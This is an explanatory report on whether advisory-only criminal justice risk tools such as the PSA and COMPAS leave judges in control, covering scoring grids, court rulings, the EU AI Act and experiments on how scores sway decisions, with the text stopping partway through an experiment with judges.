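# Whether Advisory-Only AI Leaves Humans in Control: Evidence from Criminal Justice Risk Tools

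## How risk scores reach a judge, and what control would mean

Risk assessment tools in criminal justice use statistics to estimate how likely a person is to miss a court date, face a new arrest or commit another crime. American courts and corrections agencies use them in decisions about pretrial release, sentencing, prison management and parole. Every US state uses at least one, according to a 2020 survey cited in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025). A tool produces a risk score, which is a number or a category. Often it also recommends an action, such as release without bail, using a rule that people chose for turning scores into recommendations.

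Most of these tools are advisory only, meaning that the official who receives the score or recommendation, usually a judge, keeps the legal authority to decide otherwise. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), an initiative that helps American courts use a common pretrial tool, writes in its guide *Promoting Success* that final decisions "always rest with judicial officers". But a judge can have legal authority without exercising control. A judge with a crowded docket might adopt every recommendation without much thought, so that the tool's output effectively determines the decision. The same judge might also ignore the recommendations and decide cases as before.

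"Artificial intelligence" is a loose label for these tools. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk tools, observes that most tools now in use rest on older statistical methods rather than machine learning. Some are simple enough to calculate by hand.

### The bail decision

After an arrest, a judge or magistrate decides what happens to the accused person until the case ends. The judge has roughly four options, though not every state offers all of them. The first is release on own recognizance, which means release before trial without paying money (Wisconsin calls it a signature bond). The second is release with conditions, such as phone check-ins, regular meetings with a supervising officer or an electronic monitor. The third is cash bail, which the defendant must pay before leaving jail. The fourth is detention until trial.

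American law favors release before trial. According to *Best Practices in Pretrial* (Alsdorf and Ireland, 2021), a training presentation for Dane County, Wisconsin, courts can detain a defendant only because of flight risk or public safety, and only after a prompt hearing at which the defendant has a lawyer and the state meets a high standard of proof. Everyone else must be released under the least restrictive conditions that reasonably assure they will return to court and stay out of serious trouble. These rules make the decision depend heavily on predicting what the defendant will do, which explains much of the appeal of risk scores.

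Judges typically make bail decisions in minutes, as Albright notes, and sometimes they hold no hearing. In the four Utah counties that Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) describe in *Triage Score*, the judge makes the first decision alone, from an electronic file. The file contains the charges and a sworn statement of a paragraph or two in which the arresting officer explains the arrest. The judge can also search the person's criminal history. Nobody speaks for the defendant or the prosecution. If the file also includes a risk report, that report makes up a good part of what the judge knows about the case.

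Mistakes in either direction are harmful. A released defendant may hurt someone, and a detained one may lose a job or a home within days. Alsdorf and Ireland cite research suggesting that even short detention may make a guilty plea or a conviction more likely.

### From nine factors to a recommendation

Dozens of American jurisdictions give their judges the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) at this point. A philanthropic foundation now called Arnold Ventures paid for its development in 2013. The PSA uses the person's age and eight facts about the current charge and criminal record to estimate the chance of three events: a failure to appear in court, a new arrest, and a new arrest for a violent offense. Failure to appear and new arrest are together known as pretrial misconduct.

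APPR's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) publishes the points for each factor and the scales that turn point totals into scores from 1 to 6, with 6 the highest risk. For violence, the assessment produces only a flag, which is either present or absent. Suppose police arrest a 21-year-old for a nonviolent theft. The person already has another charge pending, has one earlier misdemeanor conviction, and missed two court dates in the past two years.

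| Factor | Points: missed court | Points: new arrest | Points: new violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
| Charge pending at time of arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two missed court dates in past two years | 4 | 2 | – |
| Total | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Result | Score 5 | Score 5 | No flag |

With one missed court date instead of two, the missed-court score would drop to 4 and the new-arrest score would stay at 5.

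Risk scores give a judge real information but leave plenty of room for the judge to know better in a particular case. In New Jersey, 9 percent of released people with a new-arrest score of 1 faced a new charge before their cases ended, compared with 53 percent of those with a score of 6, according to state court figures that APPR summarizes in *PSA Research*. Nearly half of the people with the worst possible score therefore had no new charge. Researchers usually measure this kind of accuracy by the probability that a tool ranks a person who later failed above one who did not, where 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report values between 0.64 and 0.73 for six pretrial tools, including the PSA.

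The procedure is the same everywhere up to this point, but each jurisdiction then writes its own Decision-Making Framework, a grid with the missed-court score down one side and the new-arrest score along the other. Each cell holds a recommendation, and extra rules deal with certain charges. The judge then receives a report with the scores, the nine inputs, the events in the person's record that produced them, and the recommendation.

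The 21-year-old with two scores of 5 would be treated differently in different places. New Jersey Courts' *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024) recommends release with the closest level of monitoring plus home detention or an electronic monitor, if state law permits detention for the charge. Utah Courts' *Decision Making Framework Standard* (2018) similarly leads to release with the maximum conditions available. In the grid from the City of New Orleans' undated *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model*, the same scores lead to a detention hearing.

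Statistics cannot settle which of these is right. The data can show how often people with a given score miss court, but the jurisdiction that sets the grid must decide how many missed court dates justify locking someone up. The US Bureau of Justice Assistance describes such a grid as a statement of what a jurisdiction "wants to have happen in the run-of-the-mill case".

Officials also set rules that apply alongside the grid. In New Jersey, a charge of murder or possessing a machine gun produces "No Release Recommended" regardless of the scores. Certain other weapons charges raise the recommendation by one level. A score of 6 on either scale also produces "No Release Recommended" if the charge is eligible for detention.

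The tool's backers now advise against much of this. APPR's *Responsible Use of the PSA* urges courts to replace the framework with a Release Conditions Matrix, a grid used only after a judge has decided to release the defendant. Under this guidance, the matrix should never recommend detention or money bail, should not include automatic increases for serious charges, and should avoid red and orange, which might alarm judges needlessly. New Jersey's November 2024 framework still has detention recommendations, automatic increases and red cells. The same scores might therefore appear as a red "No Release Recommended" or a list of suggested supports, depending on the courthouse.

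A judge who defers to a recommendation is deferring partly to the people who filled in the grid, who may well include judges. This makes it harder to separate human decisions from the tool's influence. Alsdorf and Ireland suggest that a committee of judges, prosecutors, defense lawyers and pretrial staff should fill in the grid.

### How much of the decision the tool supplies

Albright sorts the possible arrangements into four settings, from least to most reliant on an algorithm:

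1. The human decides with no information from an algorithm.
2. The human decides after seeing an algorithm's prediction.
3. The human decides after seeing a prediction and a recommendation.
4. Rules based on the algorithm dictate the outcome.

Advisory-only tools occupy settings 2 and 3. A court that gives the judge only two PSA scores is in setting 2, and it moves to setting 3 when it adds the recommendation from the grid. Albright objects to treating scores and recommendations as one thing called "the algorithm", as people often do, because a recommendation is "a normative mapping from predictions to actions" and the same prediction is compatible with many different recommendations. Albright also finds in Kentucky's bail records that adding a recommendation changes decisions by itself.

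Several well-known studies report that an algorithm would make better release decisions than judges do. These studies compare setting 1 with setting 4, but courts are mostly choosing among settings 1, 2 and 3. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that a tool can predict better than judges and still fail to improve their decisions when it only advises them.

A court's formal setting may also differ from how it works in practice. A court in setting 3 works like one in setting 4 if its judges follow every recommendation, and like one in setting 1 if they ignore the report. Finding out which is happening requires some idea of what control would look like, and three separate tests are useful for this.

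### Three tests of control

The most basic test is whether the advice changes decisions at all. If a judge could decide each case twice, once without the report and once with it, remembering nothing in between, the advice's influence would be the difference between the two sets of decisions. Nobody can do this with a real case, so researchers approximate it, for example by giving judges the report in a random half of cases or by comparing similar cases before and after a court adopts the tool.

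The agreement rate, the share of decisions that match the recommendation, is much easier to collect, but it doesn't measure influence. A judge may match nearly every recommendation because they would have made the same decisions anyway. Recommendations can also strongly influence a judge who often departs from them, since the judge may have moved a long way toward each one without fully adopting it.

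Two imaginary courts show how a judge's agreement with a tool can differ from the tool's influence. In each court, 100 defendants come before the judge, and the tool recommends release for 80 of them. Both judges refuse release to the other 20 with or without the advice. The first judge would release 78 of the 80 without advice and releases the same 78 with it, so agreement is 98 percent even though the advice has no influence. The second judge would release 40 of the 80 without advice and releases 60 with it. Agreement is only 80 percent, but the advice has freed 20 people. Some agreement will occur even where the judge sees no advice. In Utah, going by figures in Imai and colleagues, judges who did not receive the PSA still matched its recommendation on whether to release without conditions or bail in about 42 percent of cases.

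The reports can also change whom a judge releases without changing the release rate. This would happen if they led the judge to release ten people who would otherwise have stayed in jail and to detain ten who would otherwise have gone home.

A risk tool can influence a judge without taking control of the decision, just as a good lawyer can change a judge's mind by telling them something they did not know. To assess control, researchers also need to know whose judgment prevails when the judge and the tool disagree. When a judge overrides the tool, meaning that the decision departs from the recommendation, the judge's view has prevailed. Cases in which the judge gave way are nearly impossible to identify from court files, because a judge who leaned toward detention but followed a recommendation of release leaves the same record as one who favored release from the start. To tell them apart,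 a researcher has to learn what the judge thought before seeing the recommendation, which the files do not contain.

The remaining test is whether outcomes change as the legislators and court administrators who adopted the tools intended. It concerns their control rather than the judges'. They typically want fewer people in jail with no rise in pretrial misconduct, and sometimes smaller racial gaps as well. A court could pass the test on disagreement and fail this one if judges overrode recommendations so freely that the new policy had no effect. Judges could also defer to every recommendation and the jail population could still fall as the legislature hoped.

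There is plenty of evidence on outcomes, but it is hard to interpret because most places adopted the PSA together with other reforms. New Jersey, for instance, nearly eliminated money bail in the same 2017 overhaul. APPR acknowledges that studies of such places have not isolated the tool's effect.

### The missing outcomes of detained defendants

The selective labels problem also makes it hard to tell whether the human or the tool was right. Researchers can observe pretrial misconduct only among people who went free, so they do not know whether those who were detained would have missed court or committed a new crime if released.

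Suppose 100 defendants have the same score and all are recommended for release. The judge releases 60 and detains 40. Police later rearrest 12 of the 60, or 20 percent. Were the 40 overrides sensible?

It depends on what those 40 people would have done if released. The judge may have detained them because of something real that the score leaves out, such as a threat against a witness. Perhaps half of them would have committed new offenses, in which case the judge prevented 20 arrests and detained 20 people unnecessarily. Or the judge may have reacted to something irrelevant, such as a sullen manner. Then perhaps only four would have offended, and the other 36 were detained unnecessarily. The court's records look the same in both cases. Without further assumptions, one can conclude only that between 12 and 52 of the 100 would have had a new arrest if the judge had released everyone.

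When a judge overrides a recommendation to detain or release someone, a mistake can come to light only if the judge released the person. The result of a release eventually becomes visible, and a bad one may make the news, but no one sees what a detained person would have done if released.

The tools are built from such incomplete records. The PSA's developers gathered 1.5 million cases, but according to APPR's *Pretrial Readiness* they could use only about half, because in the rest the person had been detained or the data had gaps. Later checks on the tool have the same limit. A validation study in Fulton County, Georgia, which APPR summarizes, had to leave out 13,965 people who spent the whole pretrial period in jail. Nearly 40 percent of the detained had a missed-court score of 1 or 2. The study could not determine whether the judges had detained those people needlessly or had seen dangers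 in them that the PSA missed.

### The legal line between advising and deciding

Courts and legislators have treated tools that advise differently from tools that decide, but they have drawn the line between the two in different places.

The leading American case concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates people from one to ten on several kinds of risk. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing an officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. He scored high on all three risk scales. The trial judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized". Loomis appealed, arguing among other things that the court's use of the scores violated his right to an individualized sentence.

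The Supreme Court of Wisconsin, in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), allowed judges to consider risk scores within limits. Judges may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. They may consider it when deciding whether a person can be supervised safely in the community, but it may not be "determinative". They must also name other factors that independently support the sentence. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately to clarify that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it.

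To decide which had happened, the court relied heavily on the trial judge's word. At a later hearing the judge had said that without the score the sentence "would have been exactly the same". In the terms used above, this is a claim of zero influence, and it came from the judge whose decision was being challenged. It may be true, and Loomis's own lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if it had made no mention of COMPAS. But people can't reliably say what they would have done in a situation that never occurred. Requiring judges to name other factors does little to settle the question, because a defendant with a high risk score nearly always has a criminal record that also suggests high risk. The opinion also quotes guidance in which Wisconsin's Department of Corrections predicts that staff will disagree with a tool like COMPAS in about 10 percent of cases, which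 means the department treated 90 percent agreement as normal.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) took a harder line in a case about credit, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). SCHUFA, a German company, calculates scores for how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender turned down a woman whom the court calls OQ, she asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. The company described its methods in broad terms, kept the details secret, and said that its business partners made the actual decisions. European data protection law gives people a right, with narrow exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. The court held that if a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself such a decision. Otherwise, companies could escape the law by splitting the work. The scoring company would owe no explanation because it had not made the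 decision, and the lender could give none because it did not know how the score worked.

The CJEU's SCHUFA ruling does not govern criminal courts, since the EU has separate data protection rules for police and criminal justice, but its reasoning directly challenges the idea that formal authority is enough for human control. The ruling relied on the German court's finding that a low score leads banks to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". This is a kind of agreement rate. Banks might have refused many of the same applicants without the score, and no one had measured how many. Neither the CJEU nor the Wisconsin court had a comparison with decisions made without the score. The Wisconsin court inferred a lack of influence from what a judge said, and the CJEU inferred a determining role from how often banks' decisions agreed with the score.

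The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, makes this distinction in Article 5(1)(d). Since February 2025, the article has banned AI systems that predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. It exempts tools that support a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime. A bail score predicts future conduct, so it is debatable how far the exemption would cover it.

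Article 14 deals with systems that the Act permits but classes as high-risk. Developers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. These duties were due to take effect in August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. Those uses include some in law enforcement, as the law firm Lewis Silkin notes in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties to 2 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms from the published text.

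## How advice can change a decision the judge still makes

A judge deciding whether to detain a defendant has to weigh the risk of a bad release against the harm of a needless detention. Economists describe the choice with a threshold rule. The judge detains when:

predicted risk × cost of misconduct > cost of detention

Predicted risk is the judge's own estimate of the chance of pretrial misconduct if the defendant is released. The judge also weighs how bad misconduct and detention would each be, based on whatever matters to the judge. That may include harm to a victim or to the defendant's family, but also a hostile headline or a lost election. If the judge considers misconduct four times as bad as detention, the judge detains everyone whose risk is above 25 percent.

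Advice can change the predicted risk or the downsides a judge weighs, or lead the judge to skip the weighing altogether. The judge still signs the order in all of these cases.

### New information about risk

Suppose the judge reads the file and puts the risk at 30 percent. The expected harm of release is 30, which is more than the 25 for detention, so the judge detains. Then a report shows that 20 percent of people with the same scores later commit misconduct. If the judge accepts that figure and weighs the harms as before, the expected harm of release drops to 20, and the judge releases the defendant.

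The tool draws on thousands of past cases, but the judge may have heard the defendant answer questions in court, so a sensible judge would combine the tool's advice with their own assessment. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) shows mathematically that advice can't make decisions worse on average if the judge interprets it correctly and has no reason to follow it beyond the information it provides.

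Advice informs a judge only if it contains something the judge doesn't already know. A low score adds little when the defendant has a clean record and a minor charge. A recommendation adds no information about risk if the judge already has the score, because a fixed rule converts the score into the recommendation. Albright therefore predicts that if advice works only by informing judges, adding recommendations to scores they already use should not change their decisions.

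### The cost of a mistake that others can be blamed for

Albright proposes instead that a recommendation changes how much a mistake damages the judge's reputation, which is all the judge cares about in this model. Misconduct after a lenient decision looks like the judge's error, while a needless detention stays hidden. When the recommendation is to release, whoever designed it takes part of the blame for a bad outcome.

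In the following example, the cover cuts the cost of misconduct from 100 to 70.

| | No recommendation | Release recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's predicted risk | 30% | 30% |
| Cost to the judge of misconduct | 100 | 70 |
| Expected cost of release | 30 | 21 |
| Cost of detention | 25 | 25 |
| Decision | Detain | Release |

The judge's view of the defendant is unchanged, but the decision has reversed because the risk at which the judge starts to detain has risen from 25 percent to about 36 percent. The judge now releases everyone whose risk falls between those two figures. A recommendation to detain could lower the threshold instead. If releasing someone against advice raised the cost of misconduct to 140, the judge would detain anyone whose risk was above about 18 percent.

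Albright offers anecdotes for both directions. After New York's bail reforms, some judges said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, after a person released on low bail committed a lethal crime, critics called for a district attorney's removal, partly because the bail did not fit the risk assessment. These anecdotes show that officials and critics talk about blame in this way, but not how often blame changes a decision. Albright's records from Kentucky, where recommendations were introduced after scores, are better evidence, and they support the blame account over the purely informational one.

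However, a change in the threshold doesn't prove that a judge fears blame. The threshold could change in the same way if the judge read the recommendation as a statement of how much risk the legislature is willing to accept, and followed it out of respect for the law.

### The recommendation as a reference point

A judge might also dislike departing from a recommendation even if nobody else would ever know. McLaughlin and Spiess base this idea on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's theory of choice. It holds that people compare outcomes with a reference point and feel losses from that point more strongly than gains of the same size. Here the reference point is the outcome that following the recommendation would have produced. If a judge departs from the advice and turns out to be wrong, the result feels like an avoidable loss.

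In this version of the threshold rule, detention counts as a harm only if the defendant would have behaved well. Suppose a needless detention is a harm of 1 and misconduct is a harm of 3. Without advice, the judge detains when the risk of misconduct is above 1/(1 + 3), or 25 percent. Now suppose the judge weighs losses twice as much as gains. If the tool recommends release, a needless detention counts as 2, and the threshold rises to 2/(2 + 3), or 40 percent. If it recommends detention, misconduct counts as 6, and the threshold falls to 1/(1 + 6), or about 14 percent. The judge therefore releases a defendant with a 30 percent risk when the tool recommends release and detains one with a 20 percent risk when it recommends detention, although the judge would have made the opposite decision in each case without advice.

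McLaughlin and Spiess note that audits and public backlash could produce the same kind of penalty, but they expect it to be uneven, because a judge who releases someone against advice may face an outcry, while needless detention rarely comes to light. On their account, fear of scrutiny should lead judges to follow the advice mainly when it recommends detention. In Albright's account, judges also have a reason to follow recommendations to release, because following the advice reduces the blame for a mistake.

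Judges who are reluctant to depart from a tool's advice waste what they know and the tool does not. One of McLaughlin and Spiess's examples makes the loss easy to calculate. The judge and the tool each see a random number between 0 and 1, and the defendant will commit misconduct if the two numbers add up to 1 or more. The tool tells the judge only whether its number is above one half. If the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, a judge working alone gets 25 percent of cases wrong. Using the advice well cuts this to 12.5 percent. A judge who always follows the recommendation gets 25 percent wrong, the same as a judge with no tool.

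In other settings, a recommendation can make decisions worse than they would be with no advice. The distortion is greatest in uncertain cases and disappears when the judge is sure what the defendant will do. McLaughlin and Spiess therefore suggest that a tool should sometimes return "don't know", or withhold scores near the middle of the range, which help a judge least in deciding what to do.

This result assumes that the judge and the tool's designer agree on how bad each mistake is. McLaughlin and Spiess acknowledge that if judge and designer disagree, pulling the judge toward the recommendation may improve decisions from the designer's point of view. That is a serious possibility in bail, where judges have personal reasons to detain more people than the law intends.

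### Advice in place of checking

The accounts so far depend on the judge weighing the case, which a judge with a few minutes per file may not do much. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, describes two kinds of error that come from automation bias: following wrong advice (an error of commission) and missing a problem because the system raised no alarm (an error of omission). Green notes that the bias persists even after training.

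A judge using a PSA report could make errors of commission or omission. If a clerk entered one missed court date twice, the missed-court score would rise. The report lists the events behind the score, so a judge who checked them could catch the duplicate, but a judge who relied only on the recommendation would commit an error of commission. If the report had no violence flag and the judge skimmed past a threat that the arresting officer described, the judge would commit an error of omission.

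Anchoring is a related habit in which a person who sees a number before forming an opinion tends to stay too close to it. A judge who would have put the risk at 20 percent without the score might see a high score first, adjust downward, and stop at 30. Timing distinguishes anchoring from learning from the score. Good information should be equally useful before or after the judge forms a first impression, whereas an anchor has the most effect when it comes first. McLaughlin and Spiess cite experiments in which people stuck more closely to advice when they saw it at the start.

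*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the EU law focuses on developers and neglects two causes of automation bias: the design of the system and the setting in which people use it. A warning on a bail report would do little to reduce that bias in a judge who has no time to read the file.

### Telling the explanations apart

Each account predicts something different about when advice will matter.

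| Channel | What changes | What the data should show |
|---|---|---|
| New information | Predicted risk | Scores matter most when the judge knows little else. Adding a recommendation to a familiar score has no effect. |
| Shared blame | Cost of misconduct to the judge | Adding a recommendation matters even if the score is familiar, especially when a bad release would attract publicity. |
| Reference point | Weight of a mistake made against advice | The pull works toward both release and detention, and continues when nobody else can see the recommendation. |
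| Automation bias and anchoring | Amount of checking, or the starting point for an estimate | Judges follow visibly wrong advice. Time pressure strengthens the effect, and so does showing the advice first. |

Court records can separate some of these explanations better than others. If decisions change when a court adds recommendations to the scores it already uses, information about risk can't fully explain the change, but shared blame, use of the recommendation as a reference point, or a habit of not checking it each could. Experiments can hide the recommendation from everyone except the decision-maker, or vary when it appears, which real courts seldom do. More than one explanation may also apply to the same judge.

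The channels differ in how much they threaten the judge's control. New information changes the judge's beliefs but not their priorities. Shared blame and reference points change the priorities instead, so the judge acts on a balance of consequences that someone else has altered. With automation bias, the judge may not have formed a view that could override the tool's advice.

### Reasonable deference, or responsibility without control

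Judges are often right to follow a tool's advice. If the tool predicts misconduct better than the judge does, and the judge has no special knowledge of the case, overriding it would mostly add mistakes. Letting a judge share the blame for a decision can also be justified. A judge who detains low-risk people to avoid bad publicity is putting their own interests ahead of the defendant's, and a recommendation that removes this temptation may bring the decision closer to what the law requires. A judge can therefore agree with a tool most of the time and still judge well, provided they would notice when the tool was wrong.

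Critics doubt that this condition holds. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone," blame falls on the nearest person, who may have had little control, and this protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft had a few minutes to recover from a stall. American news reports focused on the pilots' mistakes, even though the manufacturer already knew the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them. US aviation rules give the pilot "final authority" over an aircraft, much as court guidance leaves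 the final decision to the judge. Elish argues that automation has spread control among many people while responsibility has stayed with the individual operator.

The comparison with judges is imperfect because a judge, unlike a pilot in a falling aircraft, faces no immediate emergency and needs no technical skill to reject a recommendation. Elish also says that not every automated system creates a crumple zone. When a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the manufacturer got the blame after months of inquiry. She expects operators to take the blame mainly right after a highly publicized accident, which fits a case where someone a judge released goes on to kill.

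Elish and Albright also expect blame to move in opposite directions. Albright expects a recommendation to shield the judge by shifting some blame to its designer, while Elish expects the human to take blame that would otherwise fall on the system. If the public blames judges just as much for a defendant's misconduct when they followed the advice, shared blame can explain little of the advice's effect on their decisions. If the designer does absorb some of the blame, Elish's description of the human as a "crumple zone" fits judges less well.

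Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and found two flaws. People are mostly unable to do the overseeing that the policies require. As a result, the policies make faulty tools seem acceptable by promising that a human will catch the errors, and frontline staff take the blame when errors get through. In *Loomis*, for example, the court required warnings about COMPAS's weaknesses but allowed its use because it expected judges to take those weaknesses into account. Green would instead make agencies justify a tool publicly before adopting it, with evidence that the proposed oversight works. Governments have not moved far in that direction. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, reports that keeping a human in the loop is becoming the default safeguard in American public-sector AI policy.

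The best reply to Green is that catching errors is only one reason to have a judge. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, add that a person can give reasons for a decision, treat the defendant with dignity, answer for the result, and slow a process that would otherwise run too fast. A judge might do all of this while rarely improving on the tool's predictions, so evidence that people correct algorithms badly does not show that having a judge is pointless. Green accepts that better design could improve oversight somewhat.

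But judges can fill these other roles only under suitable conditions. A judge who decides from an electronic file, as in the Utah counties, offers the defendant little dignity and hears no argument. Reasons mean little if the judge writes them after adopting the recommendation. Crootof and colleagues share much of Green's worry, and criticize lawmakers who try to fix an algorithm's weaknesses just by adding a human. They want lawmakers to decide what the human is for and then regulate the person and the machine as one system. But if a court's judges turn out to be poor at catching the tool's errors, Green would count that heavily against adopting the tool, while Crootof and colleagues leave room for keeping the judge in place for other reasons, as long as lawmakers state them.

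## Experiments with hypothetical cases

Court files don't record what a judge thought before seeing a risk score. Experimenters get around this by writing hypothetical cases, showing a score to some participants and not to others, and comparing their answers. If participants are assigned at random, a difference too large to be chance must come from the score. Researchers can also ask participants questions that courts never ask judges, such as how risky a defendant seems, separately from what to do about it.

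Most participants in these experiments are members of the public who do paid tasks online, but one important experiment used judges.

### Predictions with and without a score

*Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) reports a 2018 experiment in which 554 people each read short profiles of 25 real felony defendants. Participants estimated the chance that each defendant, if released, would miss court or be arrested, and they earned more for accurate estimates. The profiles gave race, gender, age, type of offense, and past arrests, convictions and missed court dates. A randomly chosen group also saw the estimate of a tool that Green and Chen had built from the same facts, except race and gender. The tool was about as accurate as those used in American courts.

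The advice made people more accurate, but they still did worse than the tool. With a 50 percent cutoff for a high estimate, participants without the score gave high estimates to 17.7 percent of the defendants who stayed out of trouble. This false positive rate fell to 14.8 percent with the score, compared with 10.1 percent for the tool alone. Fewer than a quarter of the people who saw the tool's estimates did better than it did over their 25 cases.

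This comparison favored the tool because participants, unlike many judges, knew almost nothing that the tool didn't. Their best strategy was to copy it, and the few who reported doing so did best. The experiment therefore shows that people tend to add errors when they adjust a score without extra information, but not that judges' overrides are mistaken.

Green and Chen measured the tool's influence by how far it moved people's estimates toward its own, as a share of the gap between its estimate and their unaided ones. Suppose people who don't see the tool's estimate put a defendant's risk at 30 percent on average, the tool's estimate is 50 percent, and people who see it average 42 percent. The tool has moved the average by 12 of the 20 points, an influence of 0.6. The average influence in the study was 0.61, so participants gave the tool somewhat more weight than their own judgment.

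When the tool's estimate was higher than their own, participants moved further toward it for Black defendants (68 percent of the way) than for white defendants (54 percent). When the tool's estimate was lower, they moved about 60 percent of the way for both groups. Participants who saw the score also predicted a higher risk than the tool did in 30 percent of their predictions about Black defendants, compared with 22 percent for white defendants.

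Double counting is part of the explanation. Participants tended to go above the tool's estimate for people with more arrests and convictions, which the tool had already taken into account, and Black defendants in the sample had longer records on average. The resulting difference was small. When the tool's estimate was higher than the unaided one, seeing it raised people's average estimate by 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants. That gap was not statistically significant when Green and Chen averaged the predictions for each defendant, but it was significant when they counted every prediction separately.

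The tool had less effect in an experiment that Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi describe in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (2019). They asked 103 Americans, most of whom had served on a jury, whether each of 50 real defendants from Broward County, Florida, would commit a crime within two years. Participants answered yes or no, saw the tool's prediction, and could then change their answer. They knew the tool was right 68 percent of the time.

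Participants changed 390 of 5,150 predictions, or 7.6 percent. They switched to the tool's answer in 340 cases and away from it in 50. Accuracy barely improved, from 60.2 to 61.6 percent. The rate of change was low partly because participants already agreed with the tool 71.7 percent of the time. In the 1,458 cases where they had disagreed with it, they switched to its answer in 340, or 23 percent.

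Grgić-Hlača and colleagues concluded that predictions of no new crime had the stronger effect, since participants switched to that answer twice as often as they switched away from it. But this may be because participants had more opportunities to switch in that direction. In the study's data, participants had initially expected a crime in 1,149 cases where the tool predicted none, and had expected none in only 309 cases where the tool predicted one. The advice reduced the first group of disagreements by 18 percent and the second by 26 percent, so predictions of a new crime had a slightly stronger effect relative to the number of disagreements.

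The two experiments are hard to compare because they differed in several ways. Green and Chen asked for a percentage, so people could move slightly toward the tool's score, while Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked for a yes or no, so people had to either reverse their answer or keep it. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also had people commit to an answer before seeing the advice, whereas Green and Chen showed the score alongside the profile. The tool's stronger influence in Green and Chen's experiment is consistent with anchoring, but the other differences could also explain it.

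In follow-up experiments, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues looked for ways to make people use the advice more. Telling participants after each case whether the defendant had offended made no detectable difference, even when the tool was mostly wrong in the early cases. Paying them for correct answers made no detectable difference either. Paying them to agree with the tool roughly doubled the share of predictions they changed, to around 15 percent. Each variation had only 20 participants, so the experiments could have missed modest effects. Still, the results suggest that pressure to conform may matter more than a chance to learn how good the tool is.

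### A change in how much risk matters

Comparing decisions made with and without a score can't show whether the score changed people's estimates of risk or the weight they gave to risk. Asking participants to estimate risk before they decide wouldn't work either, because the question would draw their attention to risk.

Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, solved this by having different people estimate risk and make decisions. Their experiment had 2,140 lay participants, of whom 1,040 worked on bail cases and the rest on government loans for home improvement. About three quarters of each group made decisions, and the others estimated risk. Roughly half of the people in each role saw a tool's prediction but no recommendation. Green and Chen used the average estimate for each defendant as a stand-in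 for the risk the decision-makers perceived.

In the bail cases, the score increased the weight of perceived risk in detention decisions. Each additional 10 percentage points of perceived risk multiplied the odds of detention (the chance of detention divided by the chance of release) by 1.82 without the score and by 2.39 with it. This change lowered the chance of detention by about 6 percentage points for a defendant with a perceived risk of 30 percent and raised it by about 9 points for one with a perceived risk of 60 percent.

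The overall detention rate fell slightly, from 44.5 to 42.1 percent, but white defendants benefited more. Green and Chen's simulation found that if the score had changed only people's risk estimates, the gap between Black and white detention rates would have been 5.6 percentage points. With the change in weighting, it was 7.5 points. That change reduced detention by 3.0 points for Black defendants and 4.9 points for white defendants.

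In the loan cases, the tool lowered people's average estimate of the risk of default from 38.5 to 24.3 percent, which should have led to many more approvals. But the rejection rate barely changed, from 22.1 percent without the tool to 23.1 percent with it, because participants who saw the tool became more cautious at any given level of risk. Green and Chen do not know why the effect took a different form in the two settings.

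A weakness of the method is that nobody measured what the decision-makers themselves believed. People may disagree widely about a defendant's risk without a score, and will disagree less when they all see the same one. That alone could make decisions follow the average estimate more closely, even if nobody cared more about risk. Green and Chen report that their data rule out a related explanation, that the score only made people more confident. The loan result is also harder to explain by reduced disagreement, since participants there became more cautious overall.

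Participants did not seem to notice the change in their priorities. Those who had seen the score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who had not. But in the 2019 experiment, people could tell roughly how much the tool had influenced their estimates. People may find it easier to notice when a score changes their estimates than when it changes their priorities. If the same is true of judges, this is another reason to doubt the trial judge's testimony in *Loomis*.

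### The same risk information for a poor and an affluent defendant

In *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants*, Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020) ran an experiment with 340 judges who had experience in criminal sentencing. Each judge read one written case about a man convicted of a drug offense and sentenced him to probation, jail or prison. Skeem and colleagues chose a case in which either probation or incarceration would be reasonable.

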